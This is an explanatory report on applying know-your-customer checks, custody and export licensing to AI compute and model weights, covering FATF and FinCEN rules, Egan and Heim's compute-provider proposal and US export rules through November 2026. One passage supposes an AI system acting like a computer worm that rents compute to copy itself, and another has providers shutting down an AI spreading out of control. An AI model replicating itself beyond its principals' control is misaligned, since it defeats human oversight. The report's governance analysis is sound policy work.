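# Licensed custody and access control for large compute purchases and AI model weights

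## What licensed intermediaries do, and where they could control AI

A licensed intermediary is a firm that needs official permission to stand between a buyer and an asset, and can lose that permission if it breaks the rules. Examples include banks, stockbrokers, trust companies and explosives dealers. Governments rely on such firms partly because a limited number of companies is easier to supervise than everyone who deals with them. In recent years, researchers, campaign groups and some legislators have proposed that intermediaries play a similar role in artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling access to large amounts of computing power or to the files that make up advanced AI models.

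Discussions of the idea often treat three separate jobs as one. Customer checks establish who a buyer is and whether a firm should deal with that buyer. Custody means holding an asset, or the keys that control it, for its owner. In licensing, a public authority decides which firms may check customers or hold assets, inspects those firms and can bar them from doing so. A cloud company can check its customers without holding their property, and a warehouse can guard a crate without asking where the owner's money came from. A bank that knows its customers thoroughly may still lose their assets, so a good record at one job is weak evidence that a firm will do another well.

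### How a customer check works

Financial firms carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, also known as customer due diligence, to keep criminals and terrorists from using the financial system. The international template comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its *Recommendation 10*, reproduced by the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), sets out the steps. In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) applies similar steps through its Customer Due Diligence Rule, which FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explain in detail.

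Under the FATF standard, a bank must run the checks when it takes on a new customer and when a one-off customer makes a transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros. Smaller transactions that appear linked count as one. The bank must also run the checks whenever it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, or doubts what the customer told it earlier.

The bank first identifies the customer and verifies that identity against reliable, independent documents or data. If someone acts on the customer's behalf, the bank must also identify that person and confirm that the customer authorised them.

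Where the customer is a company, the bank then has to find the beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the company, whatever name is on the contract. Under the US rule, these are everyone who holds 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly, and one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. The bank collects a name, date of birth, address and government identification number for each of these one to five people. Indirect holdings are added together. In FinCEN's worked example, a shareholder with 20% through one company and 16⅔% through another is a beneficial owner because she holds 36⅔% in total, while two others with 16⅔% each are not.

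The bank may rely on what the company's representative says about who owns the company, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably call that information into question. It may verify an owner's identity from a photocopied document. In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify the owners again each time a company opens another account. Banks may now do so only when the company opens its first account, when doubts arise later, and when their own risk procedures call for it.

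The bank also asks what the account is for and rates the customer's risk. The FATF standard lists nominee shareholders, unusually complex ownership and countries under sanctions among the signs of higher risk, and stock-exchange listing and government ownership among the signs of lower risk. The bank checks higher-risk customers more thoroughly, for example by asking where the money came from, requiring a senior manager's approval or watching the account more closely. It can use simpler checks for lower-risk customers, such as updating their records less often, unless it suspects money laundering.

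The bank monitors the customer for as long as the relationship lasts. It compares transactions with what it knows about the customer's business and looks more closely at those that do not fit. A firm renting out AI computing power could do the same if a customer that signed up to forecast the weather began training a very large language model.

If the bank cannot complete the checks, it must refuse the account or transaction, or end the relationship, and consider filing a report. If it suspects money laundering, it must report this to the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that collects such reports, and may not tell the customer it has done so. If the checks would alert a suspect, the bank may drop them and file the report instead.

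### How custody works

Custody begins after the customer and the firm have agreed to deal. Wyoming set out the elements of custody in unusual detail in 2019, when it drew up rules for banks that choose to hold crypto-assets and other digital assets for customers. The Wyoming Division of Banking's *Creating Chapter 19* describes the basic relationship as a bailment, in which the customer gives the bank control of an asset for a specific purpose but keeps the title to it. The bank returns control once it has fulfilled the purpose or the customer asks for the asset back.

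The bank must keep the customer's assets apart from its own, either in a separate account under the customer's name or in an account that contains only customers' assets. It may not pledge an asset that already serves as collateral. It acts on the customer's instructions and has discretion only if the customer explicitly grants it. An outside accountant must examine the arrangement, and the bank must show the state regulator its contract with that accountant before it opens for this business. In amendments to its custody rule, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) similarly required investment advisers with custody of clients' assets to undergo a yearly surprise examination by an independent accountant.

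Separate accounts and retained title matter most if the custodian fails. In principle, the assets never belonged to the custodian, so the owner can reclaim them instead of sharing what is left with the custodian's creditors.

US law steers many investors towards custodians of this sort. Under the SEC's custody rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a registered investment adviser that has custody of client funds or securities commits fraud unless a "qualified custodian" maintains them. Brennan and Stolkin (2025), in *Custody Rule Modernization*, list who qualifies: banks and savings associations with federally insured deposits, broker-dealers, futures commission merchants (brokers in futures contracts) and certain foreign financial institutions, all subject to further conditions. Brennan and Stolkin, who are lawyers at crypto investment firms and want the SEC to loosen the rule,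 also recount its history. From 1962 until 2003, an adviser only had to keep assets somewhere reasonably safe. The SEC then required a qualified custodian, after its examiners had occasionally found advisers keeping share certificates in office files.

A trust bank is a bank or trust company chartered to hold assets for others, usually without lending out deposits. Some trust banks count as qualified custodians. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the US definition of a bank for this purpose includes a state trust company if a substantial part of its business is fiduciary work (managing property for someone else's benefit) of the sort that national banks may do. Investment advisers have to assess case by case whether a company meets this test. On 1 October 2026 the SEC proposed a separate route for state trust companies that hold crypto-assets, which would spare advisers that assessment.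 The proposal would also let advisers hold crypto-assets themselves, but only if no qualified custodian will take them (A&O Shearman, *SEC Proposes Crypto Asset Custody Framework For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds*, 2026). It is not yet law, and the SEC is accepting comments until 7 December (Dechert, *Proposed Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Registered Funds*, 2026).

### Compute and model weights

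Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised AI chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010. Most developers cannot afford data centres on that scale, so they rent from a compute provider, a firm such as a cloud company that sells access to the chips in its own buildings.

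Training produces model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the finished model. Anyone with this file and enough chips can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send questions over the internet. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer watch how people use the model, limit how much they use it, improve its safeguards, cut off an abuser or withdraw the model altogether. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. A developer who releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives up these powers on purpose.

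Taking model weights off a website after their release does little to stop them from spreading. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, cites Mixtral 8x7B, a model that the French company Mistral released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

However, model weights are of little use without chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on 64 or more linked AI chips. Few users own such a system, so most people who want to run a model that large will go through a provider, which could check its customers even though the weights are public. This check is weaker for smaller models.

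### The three points of control

An intermediary could stand at the sale of chips, at the rental of compute, or at the holding and running of weights.

When chips are sold, the seller or a government decides who may buy them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are physical goods that a seller can count, but Egan and Heim observe that an exporter cannot recall a chip or control its later use, and that a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large system.

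*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a proposal called "offline licensing", in which a licence provider would issue cryptographic keys that each allow a chip to do a set amount of computation. The chip would then shut down or slow until its operator obtained another key. This would make the licence provider an intermediary for the chip's whole life after the sale.

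An intermediary that rents out chips keeps control over access to them without needing special hardware. A compute provider already records each customer's chip-hours for billing, and it can suspend the service at any time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that if the state licensed AI developers, compute providers could help enforce the rule by refusing to serve those without a licence. The campaign group ControlAI proposes licensing the providers too. Cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers. It takes only about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips to reach that threshold, going by their rated speed at 16-bit precision.

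This approach is weakest for developers that own their data centres, because they don't rent from an outside firm that could check them. Egan and Heim suggest that the definition of a compute provider might have to include these developers, which would then keep records on their own use. They would not be intermediaries in the usual sense, since they would be reporting on themselves.

The third point of control is the model weights. An intermediary could hold the file, hold a key needed to use it, or control the machines that run it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the use of a key, called "model locking". The chips encrypt the weights during training, so researchers can train and test the model, but nobody can run it outside approved environments until an oversight body grants the key. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes custody in secure hardware mainly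 as a defence against theft and misuse, and cautions that it is not a complete solution. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* includes licensing the firms that receive access to weights among the US government's options. All of these measures have to be in place before the weights are released or stolen.

### Whom the custodian serves

A financial custodian protects the owner and follows orders from the owner, or whoever the owner has appointed, without judging those orders. Brennan and Stolkin point out that a qualified custodian does not in itself stop a dishonest investment adviser from taking client money, because custodians move assets when advisers tell them to. The theft is generally discovered through the audit.

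An AI custodian would sometimes have to refuse the owner to protect the public. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of its own model, which could help someone build a biological weapon. A custodian that worked like a financial one would hand them over. Bill Foster, a member of the US House of Representatives, described the opposite arrangement for chips in a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. Owners would periodically have to ask a body controlled by "trusted democracies" whether they could keep running their chips. The legislation he was describing called only for a study of this idea.

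Know-your-customer (KYC) rules already require banks to refuse some customers and to report some without telling them, and these duties serve the public. But they depend mainly on who the customer is, where the money comes from and whether the transactions make sense. A custodian of model weights would have to judge what the weights could do once released, or act on someone else's judgement, whereas a bank does not have to consider whether a share certificate is dangerous.

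A Wyoming bank must return a customer's asset when the customer asks for it. A custodian with that duty cannot refuse for long, so an AI custodian's power to refuse would have to come from a statute, a licence condition or a contract that the owner signed in advance.

No country appears to license custodians of compute or weights, and no published scheme appears to place either with a trust bank. The closest proposal for chips is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Owners would keep title to their chips and could still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but the chips would have to be kept in secure, monitored facilities. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent could be converted in place, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move to a manageable number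 of shared sites. This would separate title from physical control, much as a bailment does, except that the owner could not simply ask for the chips back.

Escrow firms already sell something close to custody of model weights. In escrow, a third party holds something and releases it when agreed conditions are met. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* describes a service in which the firm holds an AI supplier's weights, training data and settings, and releases them if the supplier fails or stops supporting the product. The agent releases the weights to keep business customers running.

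## The case for making compute providers check their customers

Compute providers already meter their customers' use and can cut them off, so an intermediary could start with customer checks using less new infrastructure than it would need to control chip sales or hold model weights. In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require providers to run know-your-customer checks on anyone renting enough compute to train a frontier model. They define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have dangerous abilities.

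### Why renting is easier to control than selling

The proposal started from a gap in US export controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them in someone else's data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Cloud companies also did not have to verify who their customers were before giving them access to the chips.

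A bill put before Congress in July 2023 would have banned such rentals to users in China and Macau. Egan and Heim oppose a ban because they expect American cloud companies and chipmakers would lose part of their market, while Chinese developers built up their own industry or rented elsewhere. They would rather have providers keep these customers and monitor them. A government could let a Chinese company rent a few chips, which would add little to what China already has, but refuse it a cluster of thousands. It could also change the limit later without having to recover any hardware, because a provider can end a rental.

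The checks would also help governments oversee AI companies at home. Governments often depend on these companies to report on their own work, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the companies have growing incentives to obscure it. Providers could tell a government who is training the largest models. If a law set safety rules for models above a certain size, providers could also refuse to rent developers the compute needed to train such models if they had not complied.

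### What a provider would record

Egan and Heim think their scheme for checking compute customers is feasible because companies have already collected most of the information for their banks. A company would give the provider its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and board members. Its key staff and beneficial owners would give the same details that a US bank collects, plus any aliases, places of birth and nationalities. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the compute was for, and find out whether the customer planned to rent any of it to others.

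Other checks would be specific to computing. Providers would look for internet addresses in a country of concern, large data flows to or from one, unclear sources of funding, and requests for far more compute than the most advanced models normally take. The government would define high-risk profiles. Providers would report customers who matched them and keep records of the large rentals they granted and refused, so that investigators could consult them later.

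Egan and Heim also raise the possibility that an AI system behaving like a computer worm might try to rent compute to copy itself. This would be harder if providers dealt only with legal entities.

These checks would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim measure in total FLOP. They suggest starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so any customer above the threshold could afford the paperwork. At the time, only a handful of models would have reached the threshold.

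Egan and Heim call the threshold "dynamic" because the government would review it regularly with industry. They expected the compute used in training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest runs would grow 8- to 64-fold in three years, and a fixed threshold would cover more and more developers who were no longer at the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Society may also become better at coping with powerful models, which would make a higher threshold safe. Because these considerations conflict, someone has to judge how dangerous models of a given size are, which can't be determined from a provider's billing records.

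### A training run in chip-hours

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a customer rents chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. Reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours, or about 290 days with 10,000 chips.

Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. For this customer, the scheme would work as follows:

| Share of threshold | Chip-hours used | Day of the run | What the provider does |
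|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Before day 1 | Asks what the compute is for, and runs the full checks if the order is large enough to cross the threshold |
| 50% | 35 million | 145 | Issues a first warning and starts the checks if it has not already done so |
| 80% | 56 million | 231 | Issues a second warning and presses the customer for anything missing |
| 100% | 69 million | 289 | Cuts off access unless the customer has passed the checks |

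The provider would probably know about this run before it began. Advanced chips are scarce, so customers who want thousands of them have to request them in advance, and they usually negotiate contracts worth tens of millions of dollars with a sales team. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, since most customers either use far less than the threshold or exceed it from the start. The warnings are mainly for customers who start with a small order and keep adding to it.

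A provider would report a customer to the government for matching a high-risk profile, regardless of these percentages, and might do so on the day of the order. If the government found that a customer had broken the rules, it could direct the provider to pause or end the service. A pause on day 231 would leave the customer with a partly trained model and no chips to finish training it, unless another provider took over.

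A provider's count would be less exact than the figures in the table. The provider knows how many chip-hours it has sold and the rated speed of each chip, but not how efficiently the customer's software uses them. An Nvidia H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second for 16-bit numbers, so 4 × 10^14 is about 40% of its rated speed. A provider that counted at the rated speed would put the customer at the threshold after 28 million chip-hours, on day 116 instead of day 289. Counting this way ensures that nobody passes the threshold unnoticed, but it also means checking some customers who are still well below it.

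Customers also use rented chips for experiments and abandoned attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times the compute used in the training run. The company in the example might therefore rent between 139 and 278 million chip-hours in total. A scheme has to specify whether its threshold applies to the model or to the customer's account, because the provider can easily measure only the account's total use.

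### Four roles for a provider

Heim, Egan and colleagues broadened the proposal in March 2024. They describe four roles a provider could play: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects its buildings and networks so that thieves cannot copy the model weights, training data or algorithms on its machines. Large providers already do much of this for commercial reasons. As a record keeper, it records who used how much compute, so that investigators could trace a model to its developer after an incident. Governments could also use combined, anonymous figures to track how much compute AI development takes. As a verifier, the provider confirms who its customers are and checks their statements about their computing against data from its own systems. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off compute for those who break the rules, and might, for example, shut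 down an AI system that is spreading out of control.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a separate matter. A provider could release its records only in response to a warrant, or the law could require it to report every very large training run. A country could therefore require providers to keep records without giving officials a continuous view of what every customer does.

They compare these duties with those of airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to some. Banks do similar work, but far fewer firms can host frontier AI than can open a bank account, so a regulator would have fewer intermediaries to supervise.

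Verification is the most technically demanding role because cloud customers expect privacy. Some providers even sell "confidential computing", which makes it impossible for them to see a customer's data. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can still learn how much compute a job has used and what type of job it is without seeing that data.

A provider can work out the amount of compute from the customer's bill, as in the example above. The type of workload is harder to establish, because training a model and running a finished one for millions of users both take a great deal of compute. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the kind of cluster a customer orders, how its chips are networked and how many hours they run, which all tend to differ by purpose. An order for 10,000 closely linked chips, all busy for months, would suggest training. Patterns in network traffic might provide further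 clues, although they left these to future research.

Heim and colleagues say providers could "likely" develop reliable methods of this sort, so in 2024 the methods still needed work. One unsolved problem they list is that customers may try to disguise their jobs. A provider also cannot tell from billing data what a developer trained its model on, or whether it ran a required safety test. To find out, the provider would currently need the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such facts without disclosing anything else.

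### The US attempt to require customer checks

The United States came close to requiring some of these checks by regulation. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (servers on which customers run their own software) to verify the identities of foreign customers. The order was aimed at foreign hackers, who had been renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers, which might not know who their customers were.

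Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21. The replies suggested that providers had no standard practice, although they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Many commenters supported record-keeping duties. Some thought skilled attackers would get around any identity check, and most said the rules would burden providers.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, extended the plan to AI training. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department published a proposed rule covering both orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). US providers would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The department could have restricted or banned accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious activity,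 or for people in a country where such activity was common. A provider could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it followed good security practices against abuse.

The proposal also required providers to report to Commerce whenever they knew of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, these capabilities included finding software vulnerabilities and tricking people into giving up information. Commerce would have set and updated the technical conditions for such a model. Because the duty covered transactions that had not yet happened, a provider might have had to report the 10,000-chip customer when it signed the contract, long before any warning at 50%.

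The proposed rule would have covered foreign customers of any size, whereas Egan and Heim proposed thorough checks only for very large users, perhaps with lighter ones for everybody else. It left out American customers, even though an American company could also train a dangerous model, and Heim and colleagues recommended adding domestic customers at the frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* objected that checking only foreigners might lead attackers to sign up through Americans, or to invent an American identity and connect from a US internet address. The institute thought the rule would only inconvenience sophisticated state hackers.

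No final rule appears to have followed. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows no later step. In text collected in March 2025, the entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still listed the rule as proposed (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). By then, Trump had returned to office and revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training, but not his own 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), a summary of the department's rule-making plans by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the rule as pending, completed or withdrawn, but it covers only a selection.

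Customer checks have since returned in another form. Under a November 2026 export rule, chip suppliers should keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

### Licensing the provider

A duty to check customers achieves little if providers ignore it. The Bank Secrecy Act, for example, required American banks to report large cash transactions, but Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce this from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive.

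Egan and Heim conclude that a regulator of compute providers should impose substantial penalties early. They also suggest rewards for employees who report violations. But they admit that a new regulator would know less about the technology than the firms it supervised, and might not notice when a firm failed to check its customers.

Under a stronger version of the proposal, a provider would need a licence to operate. A regulator could then inspect its systems before it took any customers, and could shut it down for breaking the rules. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could enforce security standards through registration or a charter, just as US firms need a charter to accept insured deposits. ControlAI's compute licence would go further and cover every cloud company or data centre above 10^17 FLOP per second.

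ControlAI's threshold measures the speed of a facility, while Egan and Heim's measures the total size of a job. A data centre just above ControlAI's limit would have about a hundred H100s and, at the useful speed in the example, would need almost 80 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The licence would therefore apply to many firms that could never host a frontier training run.

The argument for setting the limit so low is that a customer who wanted 10,000 chips without dealing with a licensed provider would have to combine more than a hundred small data centres, which would be slow and conspicuous. The drawback is that universities and small companies with a modest cluster might need a licence, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme would affect only a few large providers. The threat of losing a licence would also be less credible against the largest cloud companies. Closing one of them would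 cut off many customers who have nothing to do with AI, so a regulator would probably fine the company or ban only its large AI rentals.

### Split orders and private clusters

Each provider sees only what customers buy from it. If the customer in the example split its run equally among three providers, each would count 23 million chip-hours, or 33% of the threshold, which is too few to trigger the first warning. People do something similar, called structuring, when they split a large cash deposit into smaller ones to avoid bank reports.

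Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a deposit. Developers prefer one large cluster because the chips have to exchange data quickly, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large model required chips in the same place. Each provider in the example would also receive an order for more than 3,000 chips, which its sales team would almost certainly notice. The protection depends partly on current technology and would weaken if developers became better at training across distant sites.

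Providers could detect split orders by comparing their customers, but US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell one another. Egan and Heim note that US authorities have accepted information sharing about cybersecurity threats, and suggest official guidance or a new law to allow similar sharing about compute customers. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they share without revealing the rest. The Institute for Security and Technology also favoured a consortium of providers, which it thought could make cloud services harder for attackers to use over time. These measures would miss a customer who used a different shell company for each order, unless the providers could identify the companies' owner. A customer could also take part of the work to a country without such checks, which is why both papers call for international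 agreement.

Developers that own their chips are a larger gap. Egan and Heim expect extending the scheme to them would probably need a new executive order. Heim and colleagues say a company should not escape the rules by describing its use as internal. ControlAI's licence would cover a large enough private data centre, but the regulator would have to inspect the owner's own use of the chips.

According to Heim and colleagues, the most advanced AI research in 2024 took place at the largest cloud and technology companies or in partnership with them. Google and Meta, for example, trained models in their own data centres, while OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. A provider that builds its business around a developer has a strong commercial reason not to cut it off, so customer checks would be least independent for the developers with the most compute.

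## The case for government licences on chips and data centres

The US government uses export licences to decide who may have chips and where, and to place some limits on which customers foreign data centres may serve. Private firms find out who will use the chips.

An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, and BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Some licence requirements depend only on the destination, while others, called end-use controls, depend on how the item will be used or whom it will serve. The rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip remains subject to US controls after its first sale.

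The case for licensing rests largely on the leverage that chip sales give the American government. American officials cannot inspect every data centre abroad, but most operators of advanced AI data centres want chips that American companies design, and they will want newer ones in a few years. The government can make a foreign operator answer questions about its customers as a condition of the sale. It may also know from its intelligence agencies that a customer is a front for someone else, which a cloud company's sales team would struggle to discover.

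### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration published the most far-reaching version of this idea, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to the best models and large clusters of chips.

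Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement. How easily a buyer could get a licence, or avoid needing one, depended on which of three tiers its country was in. The top tier was 18 close allies, whose companies could buy chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and BIS would normally have refused licences for them. Most countries were in the middle tier and could receive chips up to a national limit, with separate routes for small orders and for data-centre operators that BIS had approved.

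BIS called the approved operators "validated end users". It had opened this scheme to data centres in October 2024. American suppliers could then ship to an approved site under one general authorisation instead of many individual licences (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export License Exception Expanded*). An operator might have to give BIS detailed information about its customers and security measures, and the host country's government had to promise that the technology would be safe there (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

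The Diffusion Rule added a broader approval for companies that build in many countries. Under the conditions, which CustomsMobile reproduces, such a company had to tell BIS 60 days before it moved chips between countries or built a data centre in a country it had not already named. A company from an allied country could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group. An approved operator would have been close to a licensed intermediary, since it needed official permission to receive the chips, had to account for its customers and could lose its status.

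The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, with exceptions for some allied destinations. Open-weight models were exempt.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. BIS announced that month that it was rescinding it, and never enforced it, so there is no record to show how well approved operators would have checked their customers or whether a licence requirement would have kept model weights from crossing a border.

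### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve customers in China. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the restrictions this way.

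BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order, but it concerns ordinary AI chips such as the H100.

The main provision is an end-use control on data centres. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in restricted countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries, which are Macau and 24 others under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The control also covers subsidiaries elsewhere if their ultimate parent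 is headquartered in one of these countries.

Suppose a German operator orders 5,000 H100s from an American supplier. Before shipping, the supplier must find out how the operator checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. It must keep this information and be able to produce it. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS treats that as a warning sign. Unless the supplier resolves this before shipping, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

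This presumption gives chip suppliers a reason to investigate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that a supplier cannot treat missing information as a sign that it needs no licence. A US bank, by contrast, may usually take a company's word about its owners. However, the supplier deals with the operator and may never meet the operator's customers, so it depends on another company's checks.

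Suppose the operator gives satisfactory answers, receives the chips and rents 600 of them to the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those 600 total about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the limit. A year later, the subsidiary asks for another 200, which would bring its total to about 12.7 million. Although no chip would leave the building, BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer within Germany, and the operator would need a licence.

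According to WilmerHale, this duty falls on whoever possesses the chips, even if they had no part in importing them, and American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that a later change of use could require one. Export rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but a company that knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on that exemption by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

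The operator may also have to look at its customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that computing power counts towards the limit if a customer outside the restricted countries uses it to train a model for a Chinese company, helps to train one, or provides the company with a model. For example, a Berlin start-up might rent 200 of the German operator's chips and sell access to its chatbot to a Chinese retailer. To find out about the sale, the operator might have to change its contract with the start-up, which might then have to change its own contracts.

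If the Irish subsidiary still had its original 600 chips, the two customers together would exceed the limit. The law firm says the rule is unclear on whether an operator must count separate customers together. But the rule clearly requires an operator to count sites together if they share work as a single system, so the operator couldn't avoid a licence by dividing one customer's chips between two linked buildings.

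BIS will consider applications for these licences case by case. It is stricter about direct sales to companies from restricted countries, which it normally refuses to license, apart from some sales of less powerful chips to China and Macau. BIS can also notify a company that particular shipments need a licence.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new text, images or code do not qualify. Katten advises companies to confirm that they can use the exemption, because it conflicts with the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

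Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have a 90-day transition period. They must have a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. BIS has not defined "significant volume", but it seems to mean the 12 million TPP limit. Applying before the deadline isn't enough, so an operator with a good case could still have to suspend a customer if BIS hadn't decided by then.

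### What 12 million TPP amounts to

To calculate TPP, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations that a chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A customer with 757 H100s is just below the limit, and one more chip would exceed it. TechCrunch put the figure at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The number falls as chips improve. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so about 333 would reach the limit.

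If each H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, then over the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year:

758 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

At this rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years, compared with about 290 days on 10,000 chips. The limit is therefore far below what a developer would need to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. According to WilmerHale, the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders let companies export more than twice this limit without a licence.

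Such a low limit makes more sense for controlling who runs models. BIS wants to restrict both training and running, and the dangers it lists include cyber-espionage and disinformation, which might require only an existing model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for each copy of Kimi K3, so 758 H100s could run 11 copies. The limit could therefore restrict the large-scale use of a model that anyone can download.

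TPP is also easier for an operator to measure than total FLOP. The operator only has to know which chips it has made available to a customer, and does not have to estimate how efficiently the customer's software uses them. But TPP does not account for how long the chips are used, so a customer can use 750 H100s for five years without exceeding the limit.

A customer could also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. If it joined the chips to train one model, the sites might count as linked data centres, but each operator would first have to discover that the others were involved. The same problem arises with split orders, which could evade customer checks.

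### Added countries and chip designers

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips pass to prohibited users. When it reviews an application, it will consider how well the country's own export controls work and how far its government cooperates.

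Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier reports every transaction to BIS the following month. According to the National Law Review, each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. These reports would give BIS a partial register of the chips American companies install there, but would not show who later rents the chips.

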